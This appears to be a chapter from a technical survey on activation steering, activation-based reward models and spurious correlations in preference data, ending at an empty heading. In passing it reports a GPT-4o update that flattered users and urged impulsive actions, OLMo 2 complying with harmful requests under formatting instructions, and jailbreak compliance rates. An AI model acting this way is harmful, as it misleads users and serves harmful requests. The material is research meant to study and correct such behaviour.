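$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, \text{chosen}_i) - h(x_i, \text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

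The result, $v$, is a direction in activation space. To steer the model, the developer adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at the same layer while the model generates text. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers the model in the opposite direction.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the best-known version. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes CAA as using hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in each pair share a question but end in different answer letters, and CAA takes the activations at the letter.

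People can't judge a direction by looking at its 4,096 numbers, so they judge the steered model's outputs. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 responses from four steering methods, including CAA, and from the unsteered model. Their ratings put the five in the same order as the AI judge did. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), people compared steered with unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. Three people reviewed each of 320 pairs, and the majority agreed fairly well with the AI judge (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both studies tested whether steering brought out a given concept, not whether people preferred the result.

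### Noise in the average

Subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as the topic of the prompt, but each difference still mixes the preference with incidental differences in wording. Suppose the preference shifts the activations by 1 along some direction, and the other differences along it have a standard deviation of 4. The shift is then almost impossible to detect from a single pair, but the average over $n$ pairs has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 with 64 pairs and 0.2 with 400.

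A flipped label reverses the sign of a pair's difference, so random flips shrink the average shift just as they shrink the lead in an ordinary comparison. With 20% of labels flipped, the shift falls to 0.6 times its value with clean labels, and it takes about 185 pairs to measure it as reliably as with 64 clean ones. A larger $\alpha$ can restore the steering strength, but it increases the noise by the same factor.

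These figures describe noise along one direction, and a layer has thousands. If the spread were 4 in each of 1,000 independent directions, the combined error after averaging 400 pairs would have a length of 6.3, far longer than the true shift of 1. Reducing it to 1 would take 16,000 pairs. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and errors in directions that barely affect the output do little harm, so a few hundred pairs can still be enough.

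Developers can also discard noisy activations before averaging. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which user's preference an activation reflects. Then, for each user, it averages only the activations that the classifier assigns to that user with high probability. This helps if the discarded activations are mostly noise, but if the classifier relies on a spurious feature, it will keep the activations that show that feature most clearly.

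Spurious features do not average out. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by 1 and greater length shifts them by 2 along a separate direction. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, the average contains a correctness shift of 1 and a length shift of

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$$

Using more pairs gives a more precise estimate of the 1.2 length shift but does not remove it. In the example about the seasons, A is short and correct, and C is long and wrong. Along this averaged direction, A scores $1 \times 1 - 1.2 \times 2 = -1.4$ relative to C, so the wrong answer scores higher. If the preferred response were the longer one in exactly half the pairs, the length shift would cancel and A would score 1 higher than C.

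### Directions that follow the answer's letter

The multiple-choice prompts in CAA avoid the length problem because the two prompts in a pair differ by a single token. But that token is an answer letter, so the direction may encode the letter instead of the answer it stands for.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that labels behavior in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They extracted directions from four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters but kept the directions fixed. When A stands for "expected", a direction towards "expected" should favor A if it encodes the meaning and C if it encodes the letter.

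The table shows how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer it was meant to move away from. The researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
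| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the direction looks highly effective. When all three letters change meaning, as in the last two rows, steering moves the model slightly away from the intended answer. A part of the direction with only 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part did not make the direction follow the meaning any better.

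Whether the letter or the meaning dominates depends on the dataset and the model. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about actions, the directions followed the meaning under all five reassignments. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence implies another, the letter dominated in three of the four models, but Qwen's directions followed the meaning. Developers can reduce the letter's influence by swapping the letters in half of the training pairs, so that its contribution cancels in the average. They also have to test the direction on something other than the letters used to derive it.

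Written responses are the more important test, and their results can differ from those based on letter probabilities. Gao and colleagues applied published CAA directions to two Llama-2 models and had three AI judges score the responses. On 180 of them, the judges' scores correlated closely (0.93) with human scores. The refusal direction greatly increased the probability of the right letter but did not increase refusals in written responses. The sycophancy direction made written responses more sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear, without raising the probability of the right letter.

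Cao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in 2024. They gave Llama-2-7B a question about whether to report a find of buried gold, appended the letter of the option to keep it secret, and steered the model towards seeking wealth. The model then recommended honesty. They concluded that the activations at an answer's letter may not represent what the model will write.

### Steering and training a model

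Cao and colleagues' solution was to train the vector on complete responses. Their method, bidirectional preference optimization (BiPO), starts with $v = 0$ and adjusts it to minimize a loss based on DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\left(s\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen}\mid x,\, sv)}{\pi(\text{chosen}\mid x)} - s\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected}\mid x,\, sv)}{\pi(\text{rejected}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid x, sv)$ is the language model with $sv$ added to its activations at one layer, and $s$ is chosen at random for each batch as 1 or −1. Training adjusts $v$ so that adding it makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, and subtracting it does the reverse. The model's weights never change. Cao and colleagues report that the vectors could shift a model's persona and its truthfulness.

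BiPO needs the same preference pairs as DPO but does not average activations, so *Steering Geometry* (2026) classes it separately from methods based on activation differences. *YaPO* (2026) extends BiPO by learning the vector in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few active features.

Developers can also build the shift into the model's weights. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF). RAHF first teaches a model what people prefer, since a model without such training may not represent it. One version fine-tunes one model to write preferred responses under one instruction and rejected responses under another. A second version fine-tunes two models, one on each kind of response.

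The method then runs the *same* response under both instructions, or through both models, and subtracts the activations token by token. Finally, it trains a small set of added weights so that the activations of the final model, $h_{\text{new}}$, match the original ones plus the difference:

$$\big\| h_{\text{new}} - (h_{\text{base}} + \alpha v) \big\|_2$$

Both runs process the same response, so they can't differ in length. Length can still have an effect earlier, because the first step trains on the original pairs and can teach the model that people prefer long answers. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed both RLHF and methods without reinforcement learning in human evaluations. They used UltraFeedback, a full-sized preference dataset, so this result doesn't show whether the method needs fewer labels.

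A third approach uses no preference labels. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's follow-up messages, such as "make it shorter", as evidence of what the user wants. For each past conversation, it subtracts the activations on the model's first response from those on a later response that incorporates the feedback. It averages these differences over the user's conversations and adds the result to the model's activations when the user asks something new.

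The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users, each a language model that played a person with a real LinkedIn profile. Each user had 60 four-round conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. An AI judge that had seen the profile then compared responses on ten new topics. The best version raised the Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger one. Gaps of that size mean winning about 80% of comparisons.

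Most of this gain may not depend on the individual user. Wang and colleagues also steered responses for five users with directions from other users. Responses steered with the user's own direction rated only 32 to 72 points higher on the smaller model and 37 to 105 points higher on the larger one. Since the total gains were around 240 and 250 points, a large part probably came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones. An average over 60 conversations is no more precise than one over 60 labeled pairs with the same spread, although the user supplies the conversations through ordinary use.

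### Scoring responses and generating pairs

The same direction can serve as a simple reward model. A developer runs the model on a new response and multiplies its activations by $v$:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = v \cdot h(x, y)$$

A probe is similar, but it is a small classifier that learns its weights from labeled responses instead of taking them from an average. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with an ordinary text classifier, both trained on the same 20,000 responses labeled as safe or unsafe. The probes used the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, and the text classifier was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

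On new responses from the larger model, the best probe scored a random harmful response above a random safe one 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the text classifier, so the probe made more than three times as many ordering errors. But the probe takes less computation, because the activations already exist once the large model has written the response. Developers can also use activation contrasts to trace faulty training pairs, as the next section explains.

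*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) scores responses using at most 130 labeled examples. The method phrases each example as a question, such as whether a response meets a given criterion, and records activations at the last token from attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. It averages these activations without subtracting anything, so this is not strictly an activation contrast. A search picks the heads most useful for the task. To score a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads, asks the question about the new response, and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score.

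With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method scored 77.2% on RewardBench. The same model scored 72.0% as an ordinary AI judge and 74.6% as a judge with eight examples in its prompt. The comparison with the eight-example judge is uneven, because eight examples contain much less information than the method's 130. However, the method's averages take up no space in the prompt, no matter how many examples they summarize. On RewardBench's set of difficult chat questions, the eight-example judge did better, scoring 61.3% compared with the method's 57.1%. The method produces a usable reward model from few examples, but not one as good as the 70-billion-parameter reward models in the section on ratings and choices, which scored 91.5% to 93.7% on the full benchmark after training on thousands of human judgments.

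The paper also introduces a test in which the wrong answer is longer, better formatted or more positive in tone. According to the abstract, the method beat GPT-4o on this test. For each of these biases, the method was given up to 80 examples in which the biased response was always the wrong one. It could therefore have learned to penalize length instead of ignoring it, and a model that always chose the shorter response would do well on the length test.

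A third use of a direction is to generate new preference pairs. A developer steers one model towards the preference and then away from it on the same prompt, and labels the first response as preferred. BiPO vectors suit this well because they are trained with both positive and negative signs. Labelling the pairs takes no annotator time, and the two responses are sure to differ in whatever the direction encodes. But if the direction encodes length as well as correctness, the preferred response will be longer in nearly every new pair, even though the shorter response might have won in some of the original pairs. Annotators could label a random sample of the generated pairs to check how often the response labelled as preferred is really better.

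### Steering and DPO on the same pairs

To see whether activation contrasts need fewer labels, we have to compare them with another method on the same pairs. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) made this comparison in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They wanted a model's advice to reflect what a particular person values, as described by a psychological scheme of 19 values such as achievement, security and tolerance.

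The researchers had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, each with two short responses that favored different values. This gave about 137 pairs for each value, with one response that expressed the value and one that did not. For each value, they computed a steering vector from the differences in activations between paired responses, using the main direction of variation instead of the average. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO, using a separate small set of added weights for each value.

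The test used 132 new dilemmas and the questionnaire answers of 152 people. For each person and dilemma, the researchers picked the two relevant values that mattered most to that person and steered the model towards them. An AI judge rated how strongly the response expressed each value, and they computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities. Another AI judge rated the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

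| Method | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Prompt that names the values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| DPO and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

DPO did slightly better than steering on both measures, with or without the prompt. Steering achieved about five-sixths of DPO's improvement in the match, so the labels were nearly as useful for steering as for DPO. Neither method alone clearly improved on a prompt that named the two values, which needs no preference pairs. Combining either method with the prompt did better than the prompt alone, which suggests that the pairs contain information that the names don't.

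Steering used short responses, while DPO used versions that GPT-4o had expanded into full advice, because training DPO on the short ones had produced answers that were too brief. Some of DPO's lead could come from the extra text. Human raters also checked the reasoning of 299 responses. They gave the combination of DPO and prompt 3.88, well above the AI judge's 3.41, so the judge may exaggerate how much personalization harms reasoning. None of the 299 responses came from steering, so it is unknown whether the judge also scores steered responses too low.

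Guan and colleagues compared the methods on a larger set and found a far bigger gap. They used 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. They trained DPO with the safe response as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected, and used the same pairs as activation contrasts for three steering methods: CAA, steering along a probe's weights, and flow-based steering. Flow-based steering trains a small network to move activations from unsafe towards safe in several steps, so the shift can differ between prompts.

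The researchers then measured how often three models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a jailbreak. With one kind of jailbreak, the average compliance rate was 28.8% without intervention, 1.7% with DPO, 19.8% with flow-based steering, 29.1% with CAA and 28.9% with the probe. DPO and flow-based steering also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 20.5% to 27.7% and 28.1%, respectively.

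They also varied the number of pairs for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It complied with 34.9% of the harmful requests without any intervention.

| Pairs | DPO | CAA | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 34.3% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 34.9% | 25.6% |

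Flow-based steering with 200 pairs did about as well as DPO would with between 500 and 1,000. This is the best evidence here that a method based on activations can need fewer labels. That holds only for a modest improvement, though, because flow-based steering gained little from more pairs, while DPO went on to almost eliminate the harmful responses. The results for more than 200 pairs come from single runs, and larger datasets also meant more training steps, which may account for some of DPO's progress.

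CAA did not improve with more data. Noise in the average can't explain this, since the standard error with 5,406 pairs is about a seventh of that with 100. The added vector may have been too weak, because the researchers scaled it to a length of 1, which may be small relative to the activations. But making it stronger did not reliably help. In a separate test on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, steering four times as strongly towards the "safe" responses raised compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 61.8% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 11.5% to 2.0%. The average difference in that layer evidently contained something other than a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

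The choice of pairs mattered for DPO as well. The 5,406 pairs were filtered from a set of 63,094, which also included pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses. DPO did about as well with 2,000 filtered pairs (12.8%) as with 40,000 unfiltered ones (12.2%). Flow-based steering hardly worked with 5,000 unfiltered pairs (35.3%). When both responses are safe, they don't differ in safety, so the pair adds only noise to a contrast meant to capture safety.

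Filtering requires a safety label for each response as well as a preference. Only about one pair in twelve passed the filter here. A project that labeled random pairs until it had 2,000 suitable ones would have to examine about 23,000, so annotators' work would fall by much less than the twentyfold reduction in training pairs.

### Fewer labels or less computation

Papers often describe steering as lightweight, meaning that it takes little computation. CAA runs the model once on each response and needs no training. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, DPO made two training passes through the data. A training step takes about two to three times as much computation as just running the model, and DPO also needs the starting model's probabilities for each response, so it took very roughly five to seven times as much computation as CAA on the same pairs.

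Labeling a given number of pairs takes the same time for CAA as for DPO. It would take about 630 hours for 5,406 pairs if annotators spent seven minutes on each, as they did with the long responses in the first section. Saving computation is worthwhile if a project needs many variants of a model, such as one for each user. When labels are the main expense, a method that extracts less from each label costs more overall, even if it saves computation.

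| Method | Data it used | Training it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Hundreds of pairs | None |
| BiPO | Preference pairs | One vector |
| RAHF | A full preference dataset | Fine-tuning in two stages |
| UPSHIFT | 60 conversations per user, no labels | None |
| Activation reward model | Up to 130 labeled examples | A search for attention heads |

Steering also lets a developer change the strength of a preference without retraining the model. To weaken the effect, the developer lowers $\alpha$ and runs the model again. With DPO, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) controlled the strength by varying the number of training steps, so each setting needed its own trained version of the model.

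### Preferences that are hard to steer

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for a range of writing preferences and used them to steer two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in writing summaries and emails. Steering worked far better for some preferences than for others. Vectors taken from examples of a style could also lose their effect when the model had to apply the style to a new task. A good result on text that resembles the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work in other uses.

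In the experiment with personal values, the hardest values were those concerned with power, status and achievement. They were also the hardest for DPO and prompting, so the difficulty is not specific to activation contrasts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the cautious, considerate manner models learned in earlier training.

Combining preferences weakens each one. Subbiah and colleagues found large losses as they added more vectors, with every method of combining them they used, and stronger steering made the text less coherent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited themselves to two values at a time for the same reason. A developer who adds separate vectors also has to set each one's strength by hand, as with separate rewards for parts of a response.

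A single vector also applies the same shift to every prompt. Someone might want full derivations in mathematics and one-line answers about the weather, and these preferences would partly cancel in an average over both kinds of conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest using several directions and choosing between them by context, but this would divide the pairs among more averages and make each one noisier. The directions are also specific to one model, so a developer may have to recompute them from the stored conversations after an update. Stored preference pairs are easier to reuse with a new model, because a label on two texts does not depend on which model is trained on it.

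## Finding spurious correlations in preference data

Reward models, DPO and activation contrasts all pick up whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones, whether or not it is related to quality. Developers can look for unwanted features in the preference pairs themselves, in a trained reward model, or in the behavior of the finished language model.

### How spurious features enter the data

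Some spurious features come from annotators' taste. If annotators find headings and bold type attractive, they will choose a formatted answer over a plain one that is just as good.

Others come from the way a project samples its responses, and these can appear even if annotators have no such taste. Suppose a project always pairs a strong language model with a weak one. The strong model is correct 80% of the time and writes long answers, and the weak one is correct 40% of the time and writes short answers. When only one response is correct, annotators choose it 90% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. The long response is the only correct one in 48% of pairs and the short response in 8%, so the long one wins

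$$0.48 \times 0.9 + 0.08 \times 0.1 + 0.44 \times 0.5 = 66\%$$

of comparisons, although no annotator cares about length.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a likely spurious correlation in Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences. Responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than their rivals. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with the prompt. Annotators probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since 75% described their politics as center or left-leaning. The dataset's creators had asked a single language model for four responses with "diverse values", which may be why sustainability came up in unrelated answers. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

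The labeling format is a third way spurious correlations can enter preference data. An annotator who must choose between two equally good responses may go by length or tone because they are easy to see. AI judges are also more easily swayed by irrelevant features when choosing between responses than when rating them, as the section on those formats described. Ratings have weaknesses too, particularly when they record a user's immediate reaction.

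### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal. OpenAI considered the ratings generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

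A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an empty compliment lowers a response's primary reward by 0.4 and raises its thumbs reward by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the compliment lowers the total reward by 0.15, and reinforcement learning removes it. With a weight of 1, the compliment raises the total reward by 0.1, and reinforcement learning makes compliments more common in every conversation where they have that effect.

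OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company told its testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but users rated it well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model, and OpenAI released the update. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the thumbs data, because both measured whether users liked the responses at the time.

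This is the company's own diagnosis after the event. Retraining the model without the thumbs data would be a stronger test, and researchers have run this kind of test on an open model, as described below.

### Regressing the label on feature differences

The simplest way to look for a spurious feature is to count how often the response that has more of it wins. In the example with two language models, this count would wrongly suggest that annotators like length. A regression can correct for quality if the project has some measure of it:

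$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\beta_L L + \beta_C C)$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the first response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. $C$ is 1 if only the first response is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the weights $\beta_L$ and $\beta_C$ that best fit the labels.

The table compares two groups of annotators who label the same pairs. Both value correctness equally, but the second group also likes long answers.

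| Pairs | Share of data | Longer wins, group ignores length | Longer wins, group likes length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer response is correct | 48% | 90% | 94% |
| Both or neither correct | 44% | 50% | 65% |
| Only the shorter response is correct | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| All pairs | 100% | 66% | 75% |

When the regression omits correctness, length has a weight of 0.66 for the first group and 1.11 for the second. Adding correctness lowers the weights to 0 and 0.62, so only the second group favors length itself.

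The correction depends on how accurately quality is measured. Suppose a fact-checker judges one response in ten wrongly. Among the pairs the fact-checker rates equal, the longer response is still more often the correct one, and it wins 56% of the time even when annotators ignore length. The regression would then find a small preference for length that does not exist. Unmeasured qualities, such as clarity, can cause the same error.

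### Editing one feature

A stronger test changes one feature of a response and keeps its content the same. In the example about the seasons, A and B give the same correct explanation, but B is longer and has headings. C and E are wrong in the same way, but C is longer. If annotators choose B over A and C over E more than half the time, correctness can't be the reason. To separate length from formatting, the developer can add a version of B without headings.

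This test needs new labels, about 400 per feature to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% by two standard errors. Testing a reward model costs much less, because a developer can score thousands of edited responses without paying annotators.

Editing a response to change one feature can also change others. A language model asked to lengthen a response may also make it clearer, or add phrases it uses often. The developer can reduce this problem by having the same model write both a long and a short version and comparing those. Some features, such as originality, are almost impossible to change without changing the content.

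### When a correlation is spurious

A correlation alone doesn't show that a feature is spurious, because the feature may accompany something the annotators value, as length does in the first group above. Such a feature can still do harm because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn it from the labels whether or not it influenced the annotators.

An effect that remains after editing may still reflect real quality. Annotators may prefer bullet points because they make instructions easier to follow, in which case the formatting is part of what makes the answer good. The developer has to decide what the preferences should measure, because no test on the labels can determine that.

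For example, to test the finding about sustainability, a developer could have annotators compare responses to prompts that ask for environmentally friendly options. If responses that mention sustainability win there, the earlier ones lost because the subject was not relevant to their prompts, and a reward model that penalizes it everywhere has learned a spurious correlation.

### Finding features without a list

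Both tests need someone to suggest a feature first. Movva and colleagues developed WIMHF, a method named after the title of their paper, which finds candidate features automatically in three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
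2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and uses the description to say which response has more of the feature. The method keeps the description only if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning, with the difference in word count as a control.

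On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the check in the second step. When the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarize data in a few dimensions, only 4.9 did.

The method corrects for length but does not control for quality, so its results are still correlations. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

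They applied it to seven datasets, and the table shows some results for five of them. The labels came from people or, for Reddit, from people's votes. LMArena is a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and PRISM contains conversations on contentious subjects.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points | Share of data with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
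| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
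| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some of the datasets contradict each other. LMArena users voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that turned down unethical requests. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, which trains the reward model on conflicting preferences about the same feature.

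The preference against expressing uncertainty found in HH-RLHF is a plausible source of overconfidence. The annotators may have wanted a useful answer wherever one was possible, but a reward model can fit their labels by penalizing all expressions of doubt.

The features explain preferences much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the features with those of a fine-tuned reward model, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30%, so the method may have missed many of the influences on preferences in that dataset.

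The features also agreed fairly well with people's stated reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, which the method never used. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps use only the responses, so a developer can run them before paying for labels. They show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ. The third step shows expressed preferences, the features that predict which response annotators chose.

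Preference labels can't measure how annotators feel about a feature on which the responses never differ. If every response in a dataset takes a secular point of view, the labels can't show whether annotators would have preferred a religious one. This is different from finding that annotators were indifferent, which would require comparisons between secular and religious responses.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model and had a fairly consistent style, but they differed in subject matter and values. Because the projects generated their responses differently, the two datasets measure different preferences.

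An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. They then used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to fit a separate weight on this feature, which improved predictions for that person's other conversations by up to 1.1% in AUC. A developer could personalize formatting this way without personalizing political features.

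### Relabeling pairs on LMArena

Movva and colleagues read LMArena pairs with large values of the refusal feature. In these pairs, one response correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

The researchers swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2%. The 37% gain reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to favor unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error.

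This experiment shows that the labels affected the reward model. It doesn't show that refusals caused users to vote as they did, though that seems likely. Many users may have wanted the harmful answer, so the labels that were swapped were not necessarily noise. In those cases, the developer is overruling users rather than correcting a mistake.

The problem also affects leaderboards based on the same votes. After the researchers swapped the labels and recalculated LMArena's Elo ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112.

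### Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

A developer may notice a problem only after training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) start from a change in the language model's behavior and look for the preference pairs that caused it. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Its DPO training used 378,341 preference pairs. GPT-4o scored responses from 20 language models, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one. The rejected response was chosen at random from the rest.

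After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with some harmful requests if the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, an AI judge rated 7.63% of the responses harmful. The rate was close to zero before DPO, and it stayed low after DPO when prompts lacked the formatting instruction.

To trace the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri used the pre-DPO model to compute an activation contrast $v_d$ for each of the 378,341 pairs.

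They then computed a vector for the changed behavior. They found 150 prompts on which only the DPO-trained model gave harmful answers, and only with the formatting instruction. They ran these harmful answers and the earlier model's harmless ones through the earlier model, subtracted the activations, and averaged the differences to get $v_{\text{behavior}}$. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity

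$$\frac{v_{\text{behavior}} \cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behavior}}\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

which is high when the pair pushes the model in the direction of the new behavior. Many of the highest-ranked pairs had a harmful request, a preferred response that complied and a rejected response that refused.

A high score shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested the ranking by retraining. They removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the start. The table compares the percentage of harmful responses for this ranking and three other ways of choosing the pairs. LESS estimates each pair's influence from gradients, and the toxicity ranking comes from an AI judge's ratings of the responses.

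| Ranking | Removed: 3,000 | Removed: 12,000 | Removed: 30,000 | Swapped: 3,000 | Swapped: 12,000 | Swapped: 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs changed little, so the ranking found pairs that contributed to the behavior.

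It is less clear that activations rank pairs better than the other methods. They did worse than both LESS and the AI judge when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs, and their best result from removal, 2.86%, is close to LESS's 3.10%. The published margins of error cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and the results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%. Swapping 12,000 pairs ranked by activations had less effect than swapping 12,000 random ones. Activations have a clearer advantage in cost, since ranking all the pairs cost about \$30 with them, \$320 with LESS and \$500 with the AI judge.

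Removing pairs left scores for mathematics and instruction-following roughly unchanged. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used. Random swaps had the same effect, as one would expect if most of the swapped labels had been right.

How the project sampled responses also seems to have mattered. Preferred responses from a few of the 20 source models appeared unusually often among the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair from the four most overrepresented models reduced the harmful rate to 2.33%. The rate fell to 1.17% with a variant that compared each pair to the 150 behavior vectors separately and kept its highest score.

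Xiao and Aranguri found this behavior without looking for it. They compared the model's answers before and after DPO on ordinary user prompts, computed a vector for each change, and clustered the prompts and training pairs by similarity. One cluster contained bold titles, another contained longer replies to greetings, and a third contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. A person still had to read the clusters to see which one was a problem.

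### Testing trained reward models

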